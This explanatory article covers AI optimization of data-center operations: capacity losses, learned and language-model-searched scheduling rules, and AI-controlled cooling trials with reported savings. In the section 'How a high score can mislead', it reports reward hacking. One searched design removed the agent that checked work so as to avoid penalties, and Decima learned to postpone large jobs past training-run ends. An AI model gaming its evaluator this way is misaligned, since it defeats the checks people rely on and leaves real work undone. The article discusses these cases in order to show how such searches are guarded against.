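# AI optimization of data-center operations as a source of computing power for AI

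## How a data center loses computing capacity

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. AI optimization of data-center operations means using AI systems to set the cooling, assign jobs to machines, predict how long jobs will last, and find faults and wasteful code. The goal is to complete more work with the machines and electricity a company already has.

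Lost computing capacity matters to AI developers because power has become scarce. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) write in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that electricity now limits AI more tightly than the supply of chips does. A company that cannot get more power can try to waste less of what it has. The possible gain depends on how much it loses now, and where.

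### The fleet and its scheduler

A *fleet* is all the computers a company runs across its data centers. Google's data centers used 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), which works out to an average of about 4.8 gigawatts. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015), a Google site has several buildings, each holding clusters of machines that share a fast network. Most of a cluster's machines form one "cell", which Google manages as a unit. The median cell had about 10,000 machines of many sizes and processor types.

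Most of those machines use general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run software such as web search, email and databases. An *accelerator* is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Accelerators depend on ordinary machines. The Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, and its 150 megawatts must also power the CPU servers that process data, the storage machines and the network.

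The *scheduler* is the program that decides which machine runs which job. Google's scheduler and cluster manager is called *Borg*. When a job arrives, Borg finds machines that meet the job's requirements and have enough available capacity, including capacity it could take back from less important jobs. It then scores those machines and picks the best one.

Most of the difficulty is in the scoring. A rule that spreads jobs evenly leaves every machine some room for a sudden spike in load, but may leave no machine with enough room for a very large job. A rule that packs machines tightly keeps some of them empty for large jobs, but then any error in a job's stated needs hurts the other jobs on its machine. Google settled on a hybrid that packed 3–5% better than tight packing alone. Rules like these are *heuristics*, simple methods that give good but not provably best decisions. Schedulers use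 them because the underlying problem, *bin packing* (fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible), is too hard to solve exactly at this scale. Cluster schedulers may face queues of hundreds of thousands of jobs, sometimes millions, according to Sliwko's *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025).

### From electricity to finished work

*Useful compute* is the part of a fleet's rated capacity that does work someone wants. For a single site it is roughly a product of six terms:

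useful compute = site power × (1/PUE) × computation per watt × share of machines allocated × share of allocated capacity used × share of time not lost

Site power here means what the installed equipment draws at full load. The first loss is the gap between site power and what the grid connection could supply, which can be large. Electricity passes through a main switchboard, then smaller switchboards, then panels, then the racks that hold the computers, and every device on the way has its own limit. Planners have to set aside power for each rack in advance. Setting aside the rated maximum is safe but wasteful, because machines in a large training run draw an average of only 70–80% of it, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). Meta therefore set aside about 49 kilowatts for a GB200 rack whose parts could draw 72 if they all peaked together. The racks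 still did not divide evenly among the switchboards, and Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance alone left 5–10% of the site's power unused.

The usual remedy is *power oversubscription*, which means installing more machines than the supply could support if all ran at full power, and slowing some when the total nears the limit. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites a reported gain of 9–25% in oversubscription at Google, and an increase from about 6% to about 12% at Microsoft's Azure cloud service. AI training leaves less room for oversubscription than inference (running a finished model to answer queries). According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), training uses nearly all the power that planners provision for it.

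Cooling and electrical equipment take the next share. *PUE*, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so 1.0 is perfect. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet average of 1.09 for 2025, compared with an average of 1.54 among operators who answered an Uptime Institute survey that year. At those averages, about 92% of Google's power reaches computers, compared with about 65% for the average respondent. Removing all of this overhead would, in principle, let an operator at 1.54 power 54% more computers from the same supply, and Google 9% more. AI control of cooling could recover only part of that overhead.

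Computation per watt depends mostly on the chip. According to Meta's engineers, the GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of Nvidia's earlier H100. Operators can also affect it by limiting how much power each chip draws. Meta projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce each GB200's performance by 5% and its power use by 16.7%. Using the saved power to run additional accelerators raised the projected output of the whole cluster by 9%.

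### Capacity that no job can use

The fourth term is the share of installed capacity that the scheduler has assigned to jobs. Operators deliberately keep some of the remainder spare for growth, load spikes and failures, while some is idle because jobs can't use it.

*Stranded resources* are free capacity on a machine that no job can use because another resource on that machine has run out. For example, if jobs have claimed all 64 of a machine's processor cores but only 160 of its 256 gigabytes of memory, no new job can use the other 96 gigabytes, because every job also needs some processor time. A scheduler that mixed memory-heavy jobs with processor-heavy ones would strand less memory.

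Google measures stranding by simulation (Ling, Worah and colleagues, *LAVA*, 2024). The simulator adds *virtual machines* (software-defined computers that each occupy part of a physical one) in a representative mix until no more fit. The remaining capacity counts as stranded.

Accelerators go unused for similar reasons. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which GPUs sat idle because their machines had no matching CPU capacity, they were in the wrong place on the network for the job, or users were holding them in reserve. The loss is not large everywhere. *Kant* (2025) reports that jobs held about 93% of the GPUs in a cluster of around a hundred that served AI models.

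### Why jobs reserve more than they use

A machine can be fully reserved and still do little computing. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a GPU cluster where jobs that requested several GPUs waited a median of two days, while the cluster used 29% of its GPU capacity.

Much of this gap arises because people reserve more than their jobs need. At Google, each job has limits on processor time and memory. The system may slow down a job that exceeds its processor limit and kill one that exceeds its memory limit. Setting the limits too high has much milder consequences, so "a rational user will deliberately overestimate", as Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues write in *Autopilot* (2020). Google charges its teams for what they reserve and caps the total, but Rzadca and colleagues found that this pressure had only limited effect. Jobs whose owners set the limits by hand left 46% of the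 reservation unused, compared with 23% when Google's Autopilot software set the limits from past usage.

*Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) reports that high-priority jobs in eight Google cells used only around 30% of the processor capacity and about 65% of the memory allocated to them in May 2019. The rest was not necessarily wasted, because the Borg scheduler estimates what each job will need and lends the remainder of its allocation to jobs that can tolerate interruption. Total allocations in those cells therefore came to more than 100% of capacity. In the formula, the fourth term then rises above one while the fifth falls, and their product is still the share of the machines' capacity in use.

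The waste can be worse on accelerators. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that people who write and run code interactively left their reserved GPUs idle more than 81% of the time. Services that answer queries with rarely used models get requests in bursts, so their GPUs sit idle in between. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of such traffic and released a service's GPUs whenever 60 seconds passed without a request, which freed 47.8% of the GPU time. The median free window lasted only 62 seconds, too short for most other work, but 59% of the freed time fell in windows longer than an hour.

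Some jobs never start. In the Alibaba data that Zhang and Liao studied, 52.7% of about 40 million records were for jobs that had been assigned to a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. This figure counts jobs, most of them short and small, so it doesn't measure the share of GPU time lost. The failures were mainly in background inference work. Training jobs became ready 91.6% of the time.

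### Time lost to faults

The last term covers work that stops or has to start over. Jobs stop when machines break, or when Borg evicts them to make room for more important jobs or to install a new operating system. In 2019, each machine got a new operating system about once a month. An interrupted job loses any work it has done since it last saved its state.

Large training runs are especially vulnerable to slow or broken machines because thousands of accelerators work in lockstep, and one such machine delays all the others. *Goodput* is the share of a training run's time spent on progress that isn't later lost.

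### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They describe an imaginary site with a 100-megawatt grid connection, whose installed equipment draws 90 megawatts at full load.

| Term | Illustrative value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| 1/PUE, with a PUE of 1.2 | 0.83 | 75 MW reaches the computers |
| Computation per watt | 1 trillion operations per second | 75 quintillion operations per second |
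| Share of machines allocated | 80% | 60 quintillion |
| Share of allocated capacity used | 50% | 30 quintillion |
| Share of time not lost | 90% | 27 quintillion |

With no losses, the same connection and chips would yield 100 quintillion operations per second. The site gets 27% of that, although only one term in the calculation looks bad.

Because the terms multiply, a 1% relative gain in any of them raises output by 1%. If a better scheduler lifts the allocated share from 80% to 80.8%, output rises from 27 to 27.27 quintillion. Lifting the used share from 50% to 50.5% has the same effect. A gain of one percentage point, however, raises output by 2% if the term is at 50% and by about 1.1% if it is at 90%.

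A lower PUE frees power, but that power adds computation only if the operator has more machines to run on it. Otherwise, the electricity bill falls and output stays the same. The terms also affect one another. For example, Verma and colleagues found that processors ran about 3% slower in cells that mixed many kinds of jobs than in dedicated ones. They accepted the slowdown because separating high-priority from low-priority work would have taken 20–30% more machines in the median cell.

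### More output, faster calculations and effective compute

Raising a fleet's output is different from speeding up one calculation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and automatic tests score the results, has done both. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a rule for how Borg places jobs on machines, and that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide compute. The rule fits more jobs on the same machines without making any job run faster. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This second change reduces the machine-hours that one job needs but doesn't increase the number the fleet has available.

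*Effective compute*, the usual measure in forecasts of AI progress, is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation, their effective compute doubles, but the site in the example still delivers 27 quintillion operations per second. Better data-center management increases raw computation instead, and it counts toward AI progress only to the extent that the recovered capacity goes to AI work.

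### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Simulation is the easiest way to compare two scheduling rules on identical work. Verma and colleagues could not experiment on live production cells, so they ran Borg's own code on snapshots of 15 real cells and removed machines until the jobs no longer fit. This is a fair test of packing, but each snapshot captured only one moment, so the test could not show how a rule would perform as jobs came and went, or whether users would change what they requested.

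In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) simulated a method of overcommitment, which means promising jobs more processor capacity than a machine has, and then tested it on Google machines running real work. Usable processor capacity on those machines rose by 10–16% compared with machines that had no such overcommitment. Borg was already overcommitting in 2019, so the gain over Google's existing practice was probably smaller.

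Measurements across a whole fleet can show that a gain lasts and holds on all kinds of machines. They are weaker evidence of what caused the gain, because hardware and workloads keep changing while the new method rolls out. A company statement that doesn't explain how the benefit was measured is good evidence that the company uses a system, but much weaker evidence of the benefit's size. Some statements do give measurement details. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* specifies that the company's PUE covers all its large data centers over a full twelve months, once they reach stable operation.

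## Scheduling methods tested in simulation

People who design schedulers usually begin with a *trace*, a record of the arrival time, resource needs and running time of each job that a real cluster received. A simulator replays the trace under a new scheduling rule and calculates when each job would have started and finished. It jumps from one event to the next instead of waiting for real time to pass, so it can simulate hours of activity in seconds.

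Simulating GPUs instead of testing on them saves a lot of time. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one test of a service that answers queries with a language model takes about 18 minutes of GPU time, plus setup. The paper's simulator runs on an ordinary processor about 200 times as fast, which would cut that test to about five seconds. A search that tries hundreds of rules is practical only at the simulator's speed.

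A simulator also tests every scheduling rule on the same jobs, whereas on a live cluster a burst of large jobs can make a good decision look bad. Bad rules do no harm in a simulator, which matters for methods that start with them and improve by trial and error.

### Learning to schedule by reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program makes decisions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward decisions that lead to higher rewards. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes Decima, an early scheduler that learns this way. It schedules jobs for Spark, a system for processing large datasets. A Spark job consists of stages, some of which can't start until others finish. The scheduler gives each job a number of *executors*, or slots for running tasks. Extra executors speed up a job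 only to a point. On 100 gigabytes of data, one test query sped up until it reached 40 parallel tasks, while another stopped improving at 20.

Decima's input, or *state*, describes every stage of every waiting job: how many tasks remain, how long they take on average, how many executors are working on them, how many are free, and whether the free ones already belong to that job. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between stages, condenses this into summaries of each stage, each job and the whole cluster. Decima's *action* is to pick the next stage to run and the maximum number of executors that its job may hold. It repeats this until no executor is free or no stage is ready. After each action it receives a negative *reward*:

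reward = −(seconds since the last action) × (number of unfinished jobs)

Suppose a 10-second job and a 100-second job arrive together, and each needs the whole cluster. If the short job goes first, two jobs are unfinished for 10 seconds and one for another 100, so the penalty is 120. If the long job goes first, the penalty is 210. The average completion time is the penalty divided by the number of jobs, or 60 seconds in the first case and 105 in the second, so minimizing the penalty also minimizes the average. But the cluster is busy for 110 seconds either way, so running the short job first frees no capacity.

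Training ran for at least 50,000 rounds in a simulator. Each round adjusted the network's parameters, θ, roughly as follows:

θ ← θ + α × Σ ∇ log π(action | state) × (R − b)

Here π is the probability that the network assigned to the action it took, α sets the size of the adjustment, R is the total reward from that action onward, and b is the average of R over several runs with the same job arrivals. An action becomes more likely if it led to a better result than usual for those arrivals. Using the same arrivals in each run keeps an action from becoming more likely just because the arrivals happened to be favorable.

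Mao and colleagues compared Decima with seven other methods, including Spark's default first-come-first-served rule, shortest job first, three versions of fair sharing and two packing methods from earlier research. On a real cluster of 25 worker machines, Decima cut the average completion time of 20-job batches by 21% compared with the best alternative, a fair-sharing rule whose weights the researchers retuned for every experiment. When jobs arrived continuously and kept the cluster about 85% loaded, that rule was the only alternative that could keep up with the arriving jobs, and Decima's average completion time was 29% lower. In a simulation based on a trace of about 20,000 Alibaba jobs, Decima's average was 32% lower than the best alternative's.

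These results are strong evidence that a learned scheduler can finish jobs sooner than carefully tuned rules. The evidence about capacity is more mixed. Decima sometimes finished small jobs sooner by giving them executors with more memory than they needed, which wasted memory. But most of the simpler rules fell behind under the continuous load, so a cluster using them would have needed more machines to do the same work.

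Decima's performance also depended on its training workload. Mao and colleagues tested it on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds on average. The version trained at that rate finished jobs in 65 seconds on average, compared with 91 for the tuned fair-sharing rule. The version trained on jobs arriving every 75 seconds took 105 seconds, slower than the fair-sharing rule. A version trained on a mix of arrival rates averaged 82 seconds.

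Another drawback of neural networks is that they are hard to interpret. *TRACE* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2026) says operators still prefer hand-written rules because they can inspect them, audit them and run them quickly.

### Searching for scheduling code with a language model

In a newer method, a language model writes rules that people can read. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this AI-Driven Research for Systems in *Barbarians at the Gate*. AlphaEvolve works this way, and their Berkeley team mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve.

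One of their searches concerned *spot machines*, which cloud companies rent out at a discount of 60–90% but can take back at any time. A customer has a job with a deadline. At each moment, the scheduling rule has to use a spot machine, pay full price for a reliable one, or wait. The search for a better rule repeated five steps:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains a description of the problem, the scoring criteria, the code of an existing rule and often some earlier attempts with their scores. This search started from a simple rule that used spot machines until the deadline was at risk.
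2. A language model changes the code. The team used two models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making 80% of the changes and GPT-5 the rest.
3. An *evaluator* checks that the new code runs, then simulates it on records of when spot machines were available. It rejects any rule that misses a deadline and scores the others by how much money they save.
4. A database stores the program with its score and any feedback, such as an error message.
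5. A selection method picks stored programs for the next prompt. Always picking the best one tends to trap the search in small variations on a single idea. OpenEvolve therefore divides its programs into several populations, called islands, and keeps good programs of different kinds.

The language model itself doesn't change during the search. The programs in the database do.

This search ran for 400 rounds. During the first 90, the programs began to track how often spot machines had recently been available. By round 180, they were adjusting their safety margins to how stable the supply was. The best program appeared in round 389. The best published rule, Uniform Progress, takes any available spot machine when a job is behind schedule, even if the machine is likely to disappear soon. Each switch between machines takes setup time. The program from round 389 waits for a more stable machine if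 the deadline allows, and its cost savings were on average 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress.

### What the Berkeley searches achieved

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks. The table shows the six closest to scheduling and placement. The others included repairing faulty network data and speeding up database queries that call a language model.

| Task | Compared with | Reported gain | Time and cost of the search |
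|---|---|---|---|
| Meet deadlines on spot machines in one region | Best published rule | 7% higher savings on average | 5 hours, up to $20 |
| The same in several regions | The team's own extension of that rule | 26% lower cost | 1 hour, up to $5 |
| Spread a model's subnetworks across GPUs | Unpublished code from a leading AI lab | Same balance, computed 2–5 times as fast | 5 hours, up to $10 |
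| Place several AI models on shared GPUs | Published algorithm | 18.5% better score | 40 minutes, up to $5 |
| Order database transactions, all known in advance | Greedy rule | 20–34% less total time | Under 2 hours, up to $20 |
| Copy data between clouds cheaply | Best published method | None; matched it | 1 hour, up to $5 |

The third and fifth rows show ranges because the paper gives different figures in different places. The costs exclude the researchers' time, which was a few hours to a few days per task.

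Few of these gains would let a fleet do more work. The spot-machine rules lower a customer's bill. The code for spreading subnetworks finished in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6, but left the GPUs no better balanced than before. Model placement comes closest to recovering capacity. The new placement rule starts from the published placement, then tries moving or swapping models to relieve the GPU whose memory is under the most pressure.

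These results also came from individual searches, which different students ran with different settings. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, later ran a more controlled study with three search programs and two language models. They ran each of the six combinations three times per task, for 100 rounds each time. On spot machines in one region, only two combinations had a lower average cost than Uniform Progress, and the better one was 6% lower. With spot machines across several regions, all six beat the team's own baseline by 12–14%. On copying data between clouds, all six averages were worse than the best published method, which the first study had matched.

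The shorter searches may explain part of the difference, since the original single-region search ran for 400 rounds. Searches are also cheap enough to repeat, and an operator needs only one good rule. But picking the best of many programs makes it more likely that the chosen one merely fits the test traces, so the operator would need to check it on new traces.

### A test on Huawei Cloud traces

*Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of search to write a rule for placing virtual machines. The search used request traces from Huawei Cloud, in which each request specified processor cores and memory. This study relates more directly to capacity because it scored rules by the number of virtual machines that a cluster of a given capacity could handle. The baseline was BestFit, a standard rule that puts each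 virtual machine on the server that is already fullest. The search took 300 rounds and seven to eight hours.

In the scenario used for the search, the score rose 10%, from 1,386.8 to 1,526.1. In four scenarios of other sizes, the rule found by the search beat BestFit by only 1.0–1.7%.

The smaller figures are the better guide to what an operator could expect. Even a 1% improvement would be valuable across a large fleet, but Li and colleagues compared their method only with BestFit, which is not a demanding baseline. Google's hybrid scoring rule beat tight packing by a wider margin in 2015, although on different workloads. Li and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

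Searching for new packing rules may yield little improvement over simple ones. In *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025), several of the rules that a language model wrote were versions of classical tight-fit methods. Larger gains may need new information, such as a prediction of how long each virtual machine will run.

### How a high score can mislead

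Most failures in these searches are easy to notice. Cheng and colleagues had a language model judge 420 search records and estimated that about a third of the failures were programs that didn't run or exceeded their budget, and that in roughly half of the failures the search stopped making progress. The rest are more dangerous because the program runs and may score well but has a flaw that the score doesn't reflect.

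One such flaw is *overfitting*, in which a rule relies on peculiarities of the traces used to develop it. A spot-machine rule that the Berkeley team developed on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. The usual safeguard is to hold some workloads back for the final test. Mao and colleagues trained Decima on the first half of the Alibaba trace and tested it on the second. Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the traces for feedback in their main spot-machine search, but then reported results on the full set, which apparently included that 30%. Even when the training and test parts of a trace don't overlap, they come from the same users and machines, so the test can't show how well a rule would work on a different cluster.

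A gain can also come from comparison with a weak baseline. No published rule existed for spot machines in several regions, so the Berkeley team compared its result with a simple rule that tried the regions in rotation. For database transactions, a strong published rule existed for the realistic case, in which the scheduler must decide quickly with limited information. In that case the search only rediscovered the published rule, which was probably in the language model's training data. The gain in the table appeared after the team gave the scheduler all the transactions in advance and much more time to decide.

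*TRACE*, from October 2026, has a similar weakness. Its search method also learns from system logs, and on 50 simulated servers its best rule had a cost 36 times lower than the best rule from competing search methods. But the workload was synthetic, and the rules had no information about the length of each server's queue. Real schedulers can usually get that information, so the result is poor evidence of how much the method would improve them.

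Some programs raise their score without doing the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one Berkeley experiment, the search redesigned a team of AI agents that wrote software. The evaluator deducted points for several kinds of failure, including failed checks of the finished work. One version removed the agent that did the checking. The share of programming tasks completed fell from 40% with the original design to 30%.

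Decima did something similar during development. When training runs ended at predictable times, it learned to put off large jobs until after the end, when they brought no further penalty. On a live cluster, where new jobs keep arriving, some large jobs would never have run. Mao and colleagues solved this by ending the runs at random times. For program search, Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring several qualities at once and adding tests designed to expose cheating. *Vulcan* (2025) instead limits what the language model may change, having it write only a function that computes a value from a job's details and current conditions. Its spot-machine searches cost $5–11 each.

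Finally, a simulator can leave out something that matters on real machines. Moving a Spark executor to another job takes two to three seconds, and Decima would have learned to move executors too often in a simulator without that delay. After Mao and colleagues modeled this and other effects, simulated running times were on average within 5% of real ones for jobs running alone and within 9% for jobs sharing a cluster.

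*AgentServeSim* (2026) simulates services that run AI agents, and its average completion times were off by up to about 5.5%. A language-model search in that simulator improved on hand-written rules by less than this, 0.5% in one task and 2.8% in another. The comparison still holds if the simulator's error is the same for both rules, but the errors may differ. A common weakness of replay is that jobs arrive at their recorded times whatever the scheduler does. An agent often waits for one answer before sending its next request, so a faster service receives requests sooner. *AgentServeSim* accounts for this by calculating when later requests would arrive instead of reading the times from a trace.

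### Moving a rule onto real machines

Because each kind of test misses different problems, Cheng and colleagues suggest running them in sequence, starting with those that take the fewest resources. A rough model eliminates most candidates, more detailed simulators eliminate more, and only the best are tested on a real system.

In one of the more solid results from October 2026, Guhathakurta and colleagues at IBM developed scheduling rules for services that answer queries with language models. They first checked their simulator, BLIS, against 36 real experiments covering six language models and three types of GPU, and found a median error of 6.7%. They then searched for better rules entirely in simulation and tested two of them on real GPUs. Both rules have since been added to llm-d, an open-source system for running language models across many machines, by its developers.

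One of the rules decides which requests to accept. The existing rule accepted everything until the service was saturated and only then refused low-priority requests, by which time important ones were stuck in long queues. The new rule starts refusing low-priority requests earlier. Under overload, it cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first word of an answer by up to 82% for important requests. The other rule slows low-priority traffic in proportion to the load, and it cut the median response time by 32–48% on overloaded workloads. These are large improvements on real hardware, but they come largely from choosing which requests to delay or refuse, and they are not evidence that the GPUs answered more queries.

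Guhathakurta and colleagues also used the same simulator to compare 420 ways of running one language model. They found a setup with four GPUs that met their target for response time, and tests on real GPUs confirmed the result. Some of the other planning tools they tried called for twice as many GPUs. Others recommended setups that failed under load, including one tool whose formula ignored queues.

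As a further stage, an operator can give the new rule to a small group of machines, keep the old rule on similar machines, and expand the new rule's use only if the gain holds. Bashir and colleagues tested their overcommitment method this way. Few rules written by language models have reached this stage. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the Berkeley searches as tested only in simulation, but AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg as tested in simulation and in production.

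## Cooling and power control tested in working data centers

AI systems have controlled cooling in working data centers for longer than they have written scheduling rules. Google reported a test at a live site in 2016, and Meta has run a learned controller since 2021. Software that limits how much power servers draw has been used for about as long. Both kinds of control can free up electricity for more computing.

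### How a cooling plant works

Almost all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat. Large data centers typically arrange servers in rows separated by alternating cold and hot aisles. Each server takes in air from a cold aisle and blows it out into a hot one. Air-handling units collect the hot air, cool it over coils carrying cold water and blow it back into the cold aisles. The warmed water flows to *chillers*, large refrigeration machines that pass the heat to cooling towers outside. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool the water with outside air alone.

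A *setpoint* is a target for a piece of equipment, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. A simple controller adjusts the equipment until it reaches the target. In most plants, hand-written rules choose the setpoints and decide which machines run.

Good setpoints are hard to find because the machines affect one another. Running the cooling towers harder takes more electricity but lets the chillers run more efficiently, which may save more than the extra electricity the towers use. Two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed with about a quarter of the power, because a fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The best combination of setpoints also changes with the weather and the heat from the servers.

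### Google's recommendations of 2016

Google described its first system in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. Engineers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group of networks predicted the site's average future PUE. Two other groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a change expected to improve efficiency would push the site outside its limits. Human operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

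Google tested the system by switching its recommendations on and off at a live data center. This is a better comparison than one between different sites or years, because the building and equipment stay the same. But Google published only a graph of one typical day, without the number of test days or a margin of error. It reported that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, though it also described the saving as "up to 40 percent" in the same announcement.

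Google also gave the result as a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1.0. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, that reduction lowers PUE by 0.018, to 1.102. The figure is easy to misread as a 15% reduction in PUE itself. That would bring the site's PUE to 0.952, which is impossible because a site can't use less power than its own computers.

Together, the two percentages show how much of the overhead was due to cooling. If nothing else changed, the energy saved on cooling equals the total reduction in overhead:

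0.40 × cooling energy = 0.15 × total overhead

cooling energy = (0.15 ÷ 0.40) × total overhead = 0.375 × total overhead

Cooling was therefore about three-eighths of the test site's overhead. The other five-eighths, which included electrical losses, was out of the system's reach.

### Direct control in 2018

Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a version that acts without waiting for them. It repeats four steps every five minutes:

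1. Software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software rules out actions that would break a safety limit and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data center's own control system checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits, then carries it out.

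The developers built in eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The chosen action is then checked twice, once in the cloud and once on site. The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication, and the system continuously monitors for violations of the safety limits. If it detects one, it automatically switches to a neutral state. Control transfers smoothly, so the equipment doesn't face sudden changes. The plant's ordinary rules remain available as a backup, and human operators can override the AI at any time.

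Gamble and Gao found that this system used 12% less electric power per ton of cooling at launch than before AI control, and around 30% less nine months later. A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts.

The 40% saving from 2016 and the 30% saving from 2018 were measured differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the 2018 system was worse. The 40% compares cooling energy with the recommendations on and off, while the 30% compares energy per ton with past performance. Google had also restricted the 2018 system to a narrower range of settings for safety, which reduced its savings.

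The comparison with past performance is also weaker evidence than an on/off test. The graph uses twelve-month averages, which should even out the seasons, but direct control had been running for less than a year. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, but some of the rise may have had other causes.

### Later trials

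A data center's existing records are poor training data because ordinary controllers hold conditions so steady that the records contain little information about what would happen at other settings. Several later projects differ mainly in how they solved this problem.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a Google server floor. In model-predictive control, software predicts the effects of different series of actions, chooses the cheapest series, carries out only its first step, and then plans again. The software controlled the fan speeds and water valves of many dozens of air-handling units and made a new plan every 30 seconds. To learn how the floor responded, it varied the fans and valves at random for three hours, within safe limits. Control based on the resulting simple linear model cost about 7% less than control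 based on a week of ordinary records, even though those records contained 56 times as much data.

The old controllers each managed one unit independently, so some units could do little work while others ran at full capacity. The new controller planned for all the units together and allowed slightly higher temperatures and pressures, which lowered the cost of power and water on the server floor by about 9%. That figure compares about a day of the new control with a week of the old. In a similar test, the old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues write that precise figures would need longer experiments.

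The most careful comparison comes from buildings other than data centers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a DeepMind controller at a university's chiller plant and at a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. Every five minutes, it samples about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards those likely to break any of 24 limits on conditions in the plant. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tries another to gain more varied data, because networks trained on records from the earlier rule-based control often made energy predictions that didn't depend on the settings.

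At each site, the new controller and the existing rules alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count toward the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the complex. Engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trial, so the savings might have been larger compared with an ordinary plant. The results may not carry over exactly to data centers, where demand for cooling is usually steadier.

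*Reinforcement learning* is a loose label for these systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two building trials as live evidence for the method, but does not count Google's data-center system until a public primary source confirms that it uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trained its controller in a simulator. Most of Meta's data centers are cooled with outside air, and they evaporate water to cool that air when necessary. The simulator predicts temperatures, pressures and energy use from the building's shape, materials, equipment and controls, the weather, and the server load. Starting from real past conditions, the software tries different airflow settings in the simulator and trains a network on the best ones. Because the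 simulator can model other conditions too, training can include weather the building has never had.

Since 2021, this network has set the airflow in one pilot region. Meta reports average reductions of 20% in the energy used by supply fans and 4% in water use, with temperatures always within limits. Because of the cube rule, a 20% reduction in fan energy requires only about 7% less airflow. Meta compares the new airflow with what its earlier control system would have set, but doesn't describe a test that alternated between the two systems. The 20% saving may therefore be calculated rather than metered.

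Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on records from a commercial data center in China, without using a simulator or random experiments. To make up for the narrow data, they built physical knowledge into the model, including the layout of sensors and air-handling units and a rule that the underlying physics should work equally well with time running backward.

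Over 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, this controller reduced the air-handling units' energy use, relative to that of the servers, by 14–21% without breaking a temperature limit. Some of the tests compared short periods of ordinary control in May with AI control in the fall, so the season may have affected the results. The controller also slowed the fans while opening the cold-water valves slightly wider, which can shift some of the work to the chillers. The measure doesn't include the chillers' energy use.

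| Trial | What the software set | What it was compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Recommendations for the cooling plant | Same site with recommendations off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling plant, directly | Performance before AI control | 12%, later about 30%, of energy per ton of cooling |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | A week of the old controllers | About 9% of server-floor cooling cost |
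| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants in two commercial sites | Existing rules on alternate days for three months | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
| Meta | Airflow in one region | Airflow under the earlier system | 20% of supply-fan energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in two server rooms | Ordinary control at other times | 14–21% of air-handling energy, relative to server energy |

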